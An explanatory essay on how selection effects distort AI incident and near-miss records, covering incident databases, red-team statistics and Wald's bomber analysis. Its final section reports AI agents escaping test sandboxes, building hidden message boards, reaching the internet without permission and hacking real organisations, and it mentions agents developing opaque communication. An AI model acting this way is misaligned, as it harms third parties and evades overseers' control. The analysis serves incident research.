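# Selection and survivorship effects in learning from AI incidents and near misses

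## How a filtered record misleads

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the chance of observing a case depends on the thing under study. Surgeons, airlines, drug regulators and nuclear operators all keep records of what went wrong, but those records hold only the failures that somebody noticed, recognised and wrote down. Evidence about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has the same problem. It comes from press reports of harm, accounts of close calls, published test results and the fact that no catastrophe has happened so far, all of which have been filtered. An analyst who treats this evidence as a fair sample can rank a safer system below a more dangerous one, or mistake a lack of reports for safety.

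An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system is implicated in actual harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a correction or luck. Usage varies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, also reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts some near misses as incidents. Under its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment counts, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harms and near misses, and notes that no consensus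 definition had emerged by July 2025. Two totals of "AI incidents" may therefore count different kinds of events even before any filtering.

*Exposure* is the number of chances for a harm to happen, such as conversations, miles driven or test runs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The *recording probability* is the chance that an event that happened is in the record under analysis.

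### What a count is made of

On average, the size of a record follows from those three quantities:

recorded events = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts conflate three factors. A count may rise because systems are more harmful, because the same systems are used more widely, or because people are paying more attention.

| | System A | System B |
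|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Harms that happen | 100 | 20 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 60% |
| Harms on record | 10 | 12 |

B is five times safer than A, but its harms are six times as likely to reach the record, so anyone who sees only the bottom row will think B is slightly worse. This can happen even if nobody hides anything. B's operator might keep good logs and run a complaints desk, while A is used inside companies whose staff never learn that a decision was wrong.

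American crash data have the same weakness. When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, first released crash reports on automated and driver-assistance vehicles, it warned that it had not adjusted the figures for how many vehicles each company had deployed or how far they had driven. Manufacturers had those numbers but did not report them. Companies whose cars transmit data back to them (telematics) gave the agency robust reports sooner. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA noted that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Other things being equal, a carmaker that invests in monitoring will therefore look more dangerous.

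Collecting more data does not shrink the error in the table. A difference between 10 and 12 records would mean little even with perfect recording, because counts this small vary by chance. With a hundred times the use, the records would come to 1,000 and 1,200, a difference far too large to be due to chance but still in the wrong direction.

The harm rate equals the number of records divided by both exposure and recording probability, so a count alone can't determine it. If A has ten records and a million uses, and anywhere from 1% to 100% of its harms are recorded, its harm rate could be between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The count is still a minimum for the number of harms, provided that the recorded events are genuine. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's news-based list as likely to be only a subset of the incidents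 and hazards worldwide.

### Even and uneven gaps

Missing records don't distort a comparison between two systems if the same share is missing for each. If one harm in ten were recorded for both systems, the record would contain 10 harms for A and 2 for B. Both totals would be too low, but the ratio of five to one would be correct because the shared recording probability cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this for comparisons over time, because a stable bias cancels out as long as the method of measurement stays fixed.

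The cancelling fails when the chance of a harm being recorded depends on its cause, as with A and B, or on its severity. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 minor harms and 10 severe ones in a year, and 1% of the minor harms and 80% of the severe ones are recorded. The record then holds 10 minor harms and 8 severe ones, so a reader would conclude that nearly half of the chatbot's harms are severe, when the true share is about 1%. The next year, minor harms rise to 1,300 and severe ones fall to 5. Total harms grow from 1,010 to 1,305, but recorded harms fall from 18 to 17, even though the recording rates stay the same. Counting each severity level separately shows the correct trends. Recorded minor harms rise by 30%, from 10 to 13, and recorded severe harms halve, from 8 to 4, as the actual harms do.

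A 2023 epidemiological simulation study, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, measured this effect by comparing estimates of vaccine protection with the true values built into the simulation. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among vaccinated people divided by the odds among the unvaccinated. When detection missed the same share of cases in both groups and raised no false alarms, the typical estimate was only 1% to 3% too high. When detection caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimate was 9% too high, which makes the vaccine look weaker than it is. When the two rates were swapped, the estimate was 4% too low. The detection rates in these last two cases differed by five percentage points, while those for A and B differ by fifty.

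False alarms distort a comparison even when they affect both sides equally. In the same simulations, wrongly flagging one healthy person in a hundred biased the estimates by 8% to 38%, always towards finding no effect. For A and B, suppose that every real harm reached the record, along with 50 mistaken entries for each system. A would show 150 entries and B would show 70, so a fivefold difference in safety would look about twofold. The identity above leaves out mistaken entries, so it suits only a record that somebody has checked for them.

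Uneven detection can also suggest false causes. The 2019 editorial *Quantifying and Addressing Bias Associated With Imperfect Observation Processes in Epidemiological Studies* warns that where detectability differs between groups, variables tied to detection may be mistaken for risk factors. Telematics could be such a variable in crash reports. Cars with telematics would appear to crash more often because their makers hear about a larger share of their crashes.

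### Wald's missing aircraft

*Survivorship bias* is a selection effect in which people treat cases that passed through a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. In the story usually told to illustrate it, American officers in the Second World War wanted to armour their bombers where returning planes had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with few holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

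Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* (2016), checked the story against the documents and found little support for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and give no advice on armour. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits fell uniformly over the planes. So the story has a sound core, but Wald can only be shown to have done a calculation.

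Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint of the memoranda, starts from counts alone. In one example 400 planes set out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Nobody can inspect the other 20. Wald supposed that enemy fire had downed them all and that each hit carried the same risk, whatever hits had come before. Call the chance of surviving a single hit q. If 32 planes came home with exactly one hit, then 32/q planes must have taken exactly one. By the same reasoning 20/q² planes took two, and so on. Since 320 of the 400 went untouched, the planes with hits must add up to 80:

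32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so a hit brought a plane down about 15% of the time. The equation can also be used to estimate how many hits the missing planes took. About 38 planes took one hit, and 32 of them returned, while only two of the four or five that took five hits did.

Another of Wald's examples, which he calls hypothetical, uses the locations of the hits. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's area but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. The fuselage has 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the hits. If enemy fire strikes each part in proportion to its area, some planes hit in the engines must not have returned. For each part, Wald multiplied the overall chance of surviving a hit by the part's share of hits divided by its share of area. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 0.61, so a hit there downs the plane 39% of the time,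 against 5% for the fuselage. Someone counting holes would have ranked the fuselage as the more dangerous place to be hit, because returning planes had twice as many holes there as in the engines.

Wald's correction worked because he knew how many planes had set out and could use the area of each part of the plane to estimate where the hits would have been if every plane had returned. Without those areas, his method gives only a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit. People who study AI failures usually have less information. According to Mengesha and colleagues, data on deployment and use do not exist or are not public for most kinds of AI harm.

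A filter does not always spoil the evidence, though. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a paper on past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them, Thomas (2024) imagines ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher went looking for centenarians, the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack is little or no evidence about the diet, because the search would presumably have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher picked the ten at random in their youth and all of them reached 100, that is good evidence for the diet. The ten people could be the same in both cases, and only the way they were chosen differs. How much a clean five-year history shows about an AI product likewise depends on whether somebody followed the product from its launch or singled it out afterwards because its history was clean.

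### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayesian updating makes such judgements quantitative. As Thomas puts it, new evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they make it. The *likelihood ratio* measures this shift by dividing the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

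Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench. This result barely helps distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 prompts from a rate of 1 in 2,000. A clean run has a 59% chance under the higher rate and a 77% chance under the lower, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 44%. The same clean run is much better at distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, because finding no harm is informative when there was good reason to expect some. The ratio is then about 0.07, and a belief of 50% in the higher rate drops to 7%.

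The same calculation also depends on the probability that a harm is recorded. Suppose an office uses an AI system for 10,000 decisions, and people disagree about whether it harms someone once in 1,000 decisions or once in 10,000. The higher rate implies about ten harms and the lower about one. If every harm were recorded, an empty record would be some 8,000 times less probable under the higher rate than under the lower, which would all but rule out the higher rate. If only one harm in a hundred were recorded, an empty record would be about 9% less probable under the higher rate, and should barely change anyone's view. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers not to conclude that a country or an industry is free of incidents because the database lists none there.

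### The rule of three

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate if the number of trials is known and a failure in any of them would have been visible. If no event occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations to use this "rule of three", and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At a failure rate of p, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

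For 520 clean trials, the bound is 3/520, or about 0.6%. A system with that failure rate would still get through 520 trials without failing about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 5,800 times in a million uses.

Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent and the scoring is accurate. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the test amounts to 52 trials and the bound rises to about 6%. If the scorer catches only half of the harmful answers, the original bound doubles to 1.2%. The bound also applies only to prompts like the tested ones, so the rate may differ for users who ask for other things.

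The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that an upper bound chosen to be conservative may backfire in later decisions, and recommends starting from whatever is already known about the rate. Starting assumptions that are meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 520 trials without a failure, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand gives an expected rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.10%. The upper bound of 0.6% is three to six times as high. A hospital that used it as the expected failure rate of a new tool might reject the tool and keep an older method that fails 0.3% of the time, even though the new tool is safer on either estimate.

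## Tracing how AI failures enter or miss the record

The recording probability combines several steps, and a case can drop out at any of them. Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public database of AI incidents as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the report has to enter a database, and the event has to fit the database's definitions. A model's release is an earlier filter, because the model can't harm the public before then.

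### Release

Developers hold back some of the models they test. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of these models. An unreleased model harms no customers, so a record of deployed systems omits it, however badly it behaved.

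The absence of withheld models from the incident record is a problem for anyone who uses it to judge what companies can build or may release next, though not for somebody who only wants to know how safe today's products are. Suppose developers build 100 models. Half of them cause one harm per million conversations and the other half cause 100. Tests lead the developers to hold back 40 of the 50 dangerous models and none of the safe ones. If people use the released models equally, the average in the record will be 17.5 harms per million conversations, while the average for all the models built is 50.5. If competition later pushed the developers to release everything, the harm rate would nearly triple, even though they were building the same kinds of models as before.

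Testing also changes which kinds of failure are left to observe. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that safety evaluations judge a chatbot turn by turn, so they can miss emotional dependence that builds over weeks. If tests catch most models that give dangerous answers but few that foster dependence, dangerous answers will be rarer in the deployment record than among the models developers build, for the same reason that the returning planes in Wald's example had few holes in their engines.

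Some laboratory findings reach the databases through the press. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), for instance, has an entry from September 2026 about AI agents that developed opaque communication in simulated environments.

### From a harm to a report

Once a system is in use, a harm can escape detection because no single person can see it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a case in which YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. A viewer could not have known that others were getting fewer of them. Slow harms are also easy to miss. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot usually has no date or witnesses, unlike an event Jiao and colleagues describe, in which a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a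 gun and armed police handcuffed the student.

Attribution fails when victims know that something went wrong but don't know that AI was involved, or whose AI it was. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan sees only the letter, not the model that scored the application. Booth (2026) notes in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tools the scammers used. A ranking of companies by number of incidents therefore partly reflects how easy each company is to identify.

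Even an investigator with full access may be unable to determine whether an AI system caused a harm, because that requires knowing whether the harm would have happened without it. Companies can use this uncertainty to deflect blame. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

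Somebody must also keep evidence. Paeth and colleagues warn that a system's logs may not capture enough, and that people may destroy or corrupt them. Physical evidence is not always necessary, though. When AI-generated nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, the police recovered no images. The case might have gone unrecorded if the families had kept quiet, but it became one of the best documented in AIID because parents organised, the council responded and the press covered it.

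Disclosure depends heavily on outsiders. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies reported only 33 of the incidents in their filings. A few places legally require AI failures to be reported, but only in serious cases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, governments also suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security. Failed attacks tend to go unreported too, because attackers don't announce them.

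### Multiplying through the chain

Mengesha and colleagues contrast a harm that becomes public with one that does not. In the first, an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, and the company issues a statement. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

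The pass rates below are made up to show the arithmetic. Each is the share of cases that get through a filter out of those that reach it. Both columns start with 10,000 failures that would happen if developers released every system they built.

| Filter | Chatbot: pass rate | Chatbot: cases left | Credit scoring: pass rate | Credit scoring: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60% | 6,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
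| Detection | 95% | 5,700 | 10% | 950 |
| Attribution to AI | 95% | 5,415 | 30% | 285 |
| Recording | 90% | 4,874 | 50% | 143 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 3,899 | 10% | 14 |
| Capture by a database | 70% | 2,729 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Fit with its definitions | 95% | 2,593 | 60% | 1.7 |

The recording probability, which covers every filter after release, is 43% for the chatbot failures and about 0.018% for the credit-scoring harms, a ratio of 2,400 to one. Yet even the strictest credit-scoring filter lets through one case in ten. In this example, however, the credit-scoring harms are more likely to get through to release, because a developer is more likely to notice a chatbot's shocking answers before launch than a lender is to notice a pattern across postcodes.

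At these rates, a database with 1,000 such chatbot failures and one such credit-scoring harm would represent about 2,300 chatbot failures and 5,600 credit-scoring harms. The second figure is close to a guess, because it rests on a single entry and six uncertain rates. Even if the database's editors captured every published report, they would still record fewer than nine of the 10,000 credit-scoring cases.

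Multiplying the pass rates of successive filters gives the share of cases that reach the record only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the previous filter. Suppose half of all cases harm well-connected people and pass each of two filters 90% of the time, while the other half pass each filter 10% of the time. Across all cases, the average pass rate is 50% at each filter, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. The true share is 41%, because cases that pass the first filter are more likely to pass the second. Of every 82 cases that pass both filters, 81 involve well-connected victims.

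### How the three databases choose their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, which its editors review and group into incidents. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each, and the other 934 were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically, although some use keyword alerts or machine translation.

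The group was already small two years earlier. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted nearly half of the 657 incidents that AIID held in May 2024. What so few people read and care about can affect which incidents are recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about the police's use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect that this may reflect the interests of a few editors who submitted many of the reports. They also decided not to measure public attention by the number of articles per incident, after one prolific submitter told them of stopping when new articles had nothing more to add or when time ran out.

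AIID has grown since May. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and, in a later roundup, 148 from May to July. The newest entry was then number 1,618, so the total was probably a little over 1,600. Because incidents can be added years after they happen, these counts don't measure how many occurred in those months. In the spring of 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database (2026) added several deepfake videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024, along with similar cases from Albania, Kosovo and Bulgaria.

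Such delays are common. For incidents where the sources gave both dates, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date in the database fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of them. In a chart by date of occurrence, the count for the latest year will therefore look too low for a long time. A chart by date of entry doesn't have this dip, but it mixes old harms with new ones and rises whenever the editors work faster.

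AIM draws on news coverage instead of submissions. The news service Event Registry supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. In May 2026, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as AIID. The OECD's page showed totals of roughly 17,000 and 17,600 on two readings in mid-September.

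Part of AIM's lead comes from counting the same incident more than once. The software processes news in a rolling window of four days, so it may treat articles that appear further apart as separate events. A fatal crash in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a verdict the next year could be counted as three incidents. AIM also picks up trend stories that describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their search for cases of chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

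The third database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Like AIID, it accepts submissions from anyone and has people review them. It held 905 incidents in May 2024. It also covers controversies, and Agarwal and Nene point to entries that other definitions of an incident might exclude, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. However, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that AIAAIC describes an incident as a "sudden" event, so harms that accumulate without a trigger, such as the gradual loss of people's critical thinking, are unlikely to appear.

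The choice of database should depend on the question. In 2024, AIAAIC recorded the country and sector of each incident and AIID did not, while AIID named the people or groups who were harmed. Li and colleagues excluded AIM from their study because it is automated and uses a broader definition. Researchers who want the broadest coverage will prefer AIM, but they have to clean its data first.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases. They used language models to discard AIM stories that did not report actual harm involving AI, and then to decide which records described the same incident. The merged list contained 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which AIM alone supplied 6,129 and the other two databases 2,872. AIM listed some 17,000 incidents and hazards at about that time. The merged list may still contain duplicates, because the researchers told the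 models to keep records separate when in doubt, which reduces the risk of losing an incident through a wrong merge.

Even in a clean list of incidents, one entry can cover many separate harms. An algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned, but AIID has a single entry for all of this. Paeth and colleagues explain that the editors could hardly say when the harm began or ended, or whether to count each family as a separate incident. Similarly, a chatbot that rarely invents facts may still mislead thousands of people in much the same way, and each case may or may not get its own entry.

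### Countries, languages and companies

In May 2024, 424 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC were American, compared with 59 from the United Kingdom, 53 from China and 21 from India. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in incidents, since Americans may have used more AI. In AIID at the same date, the eight most common sources were all English-language British or American outlets, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. Richards and colleagues add that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach AIID, almost all of them through articles in English.

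The Croatian deepfakes show how one batch of submissions can change how a region appears in AIID. Those cases were not in the database in 2025, and someone who sorted it by date of entry in 2026 might have thought a wave of scams had just reached the Balkans.

Large technology companies also account for a large share of recorded incidents. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents that AIID held in March 2025, with 4,743 reports, and sorted them by developer, deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and the people harmed. Sixteen big technology companies appeared as developer or deployer in 35% of incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation was both. The incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary life in 39% of cases, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, and some harmed more than one of these groups. In 9.4% of incidents neither the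 developer nor the deployer was known, and four out of five of these involved deepfakes.

Greater use may explain part of the 35%, but big companies are also easier to name and make better stories. Richards and colleagues stress that their figures describe the database, not AI harms in general.

Requiring a named company can also distort the mix of harms. In the merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues, misuse by malicious people made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 they could compare with company filings, mainly because many misuse cases had no company named in the records. The share of failures of the AI systems themselves rose from 13% to 30%. An analyst who started with only the incidents linked to a known company would have concluded that misuse was a minor problem.

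### Kinds of harm

Company filings also record AI risks, with their own selection effects. Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had told investors about the kinds of harm that their AI went on to cause. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, mostly with language models. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, only beforehand in 7, and neither time in 950.

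By the next filing, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include false information, poor reliability and security holes. They had done so for 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem or a concentration of power. This difference does not prove concealment, because SEC rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm spread across society may never cost the company anything.

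The gap between social system harms and system failures narrows when incidents are sorted into seven broad categories instead of 24 types. The share of social system harms whose risk was never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. With either sorting, a reader of these filings would learn much more about unreliable AI products than about AI's harms to society.

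Jiao and colleagues gathered 1,331 incidents that involved a minor and either plausible harm or a credible risk of it, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Outside a pilot set, two researchers independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure most directly responsible. The most common harms to the child were to dignity and identity (475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation), followed by psychological harms (409, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use).

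Jiao and colleagues caution that this ranking reflects which harms become public. A sexualised image that spreads through a school leads to complaints and police reports, whereas dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. The counts of 316 and 79 therefore don't show that sexualisation is four times as common.

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents to the way people and organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures of the model and 59 to the handling of private data. These numbers fit their inference that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate the harms that reports most often document. Such tests may still be important, because if they work, they stop many faulty models before release, and those models then cause no incidents to count. Agreement between the coders on the type of failure was also only moderate, and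 Jiao and colleagues call their findings on causes provisional.

Li and colleagues drew 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, and most of them harmed people who were not using the system. This may well be true of generative AI harms as a whole, since deepfakes and scams target people other than the user. Detection may also explain part of the pattern, because a fake video of a politician is public from the start, while bad advice to a user can stay in a private conversation.

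Analysts increasingly rely on software to label incidents, which may add errors. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify AIID's reports along five taxonomies. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested whether eight language models were as consistent as expert human reviewers. An analyst who relies on such labels should check a sample by hand, particularly for types of harm that are rare in the database, where a few wrong labels can greatly change the count.

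### The case for news as a source

AIID's editors know about these gaps. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, that not all of those reach the database, and that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Atherton still considers news one of the best public sources for now, because companies seldom disclose their failures voluntarily, mandatory reports cover only the most serious ones, and journalists can write about any system in any industry without the company's permission.

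For some purposes a biased collection is good enough. One genuine case proves that a failure can happen, even if the database has missed many others. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can look up how similar tools have failed and ask the seller about each problem. The stated purpose of the AI Incident Database, to learn from experience in order to prevent or mitigate bad outcomes, is of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues also consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even where some incidents are counted twice, because so many others are missing. That judgement applies to totals, and for a narrow question, such as the one where 77 entries shrank to three cases, it is safer to remove the duplicates first.

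Richards and colleagues used AIID to study how people and companies react after a failure. They examined 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response, 163 reports in all. Only five of those reports were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer. The rest mostly recorded what victims, legislators and others did, or quoted companies that had answered journalists' questions. Responses did not seem more likely when one organisation was clearly responsible. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses.

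Comparing recorded cases does not require knowing how many harms went unrecorded, but selection can still affect the results. A company's response may be what drew press attention to an incident, and 48 incidents is a small sample. Richards and colleagues therefore call some of their findings tentative, including the impression that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do.

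News is weakest on technical causes. AIID was patterned on aviation's accident databases, but those rest on investigations by specialists, and newspaper articles seldom explain why a model failed. One exception is the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators investigated it and published their findings, and the researcher Macrae identified 24 separate sources of risk from the reports.

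## Searching for incidents that nobody noticed

AI developers keep logs of what their models do, so an incident that nobody noticed when it happened may still be recorded in them. A *retrospective review* is a search of stored logs for such incidents. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests, and some of these cases were found only through such reviews. The number of known cases at any point depended on who had searched, in which logs and for what reason.

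### One disclosure leads to another

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

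OpenAI had earlier chances to find the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the board or what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the board, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents had set up another board, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

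OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to begin its own review on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network and was told in the prompt that it had no internet access. The connection was actually open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside security company, had built the test environments, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until the review.

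By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A database that relies on victims or journalists would probably have missed both cases.

In August Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that the July search had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, older than the other three. Anthropic then searched far more widely, as it reported in September.

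| Anthropic's search | Reason for searching | Logs searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April |
| August | Transcripts for METR | A set left out in July | One incident in one run, from January |
| Wider search | The fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

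Other organisations also searched for incidents, or had reason to. On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after a testing partner's mistake gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) identified the partner as Irregular. Google also confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems, The Indian Express reported in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). At the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

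People outside the companies can also search for incidents. *Edition 14* of the newsletter *readwrite* (Hakan, 2026) describes an online group that looks for traces AI agents leave on the open web. One member correctly identified a malicious software package that Claude had uploaded in one of the July cases. Anthropic had already disclosed that incident, so the discovery did not add to the number of known incidents, but it shows that some evidence exists outside the developer's logs.

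At least part of the apparent surge in incidents came from searching for incidents that had gone unnoticed. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) called Meta's case the third of its kind in recent weeks, but the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed within about six weeks went back as far as January. The cases at Anthropic and Meta also involved the same testing partner, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than two unconnected cases would be.

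A later investigation raised the known size of the OpenAI incident without adding to the count of incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Only one or two agents were previously believed to be involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators were two METR staff members and a scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

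### What six runs in 141,006 can show

Six of the 141,006 runs ended in an intrusion, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If each run had the same small, independent chance of ending that way, the number of intrusions would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Under that model, a count of six gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 13.1 for the expected number, or 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs.

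That interval is too narrow, because four of the six runs repeated the same scenario. Its fictional company happened to share a name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company in all four. The count would have been two without this coincidence, and another like it might have raised the count to ten.

A rough correction treats the three incidents as independent events of sizes four, one and one. It estimates the variance of the total as the sum of the squared sizes, 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, instead of the 6 that the Poisson model implies. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 1.7. Even this correction is probably too small, because all three incidents depended on a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a single partner.

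The choice of denominator matters much more. With the fourth incident included, Anthropic had found seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or 1.5 per 100 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although six of the seven runs are the same. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign that the model had reached the internet, so they may have offered little or no opportunity for this kind of harm. The first denominator may also be too large, because it covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If only 1,000 of those runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

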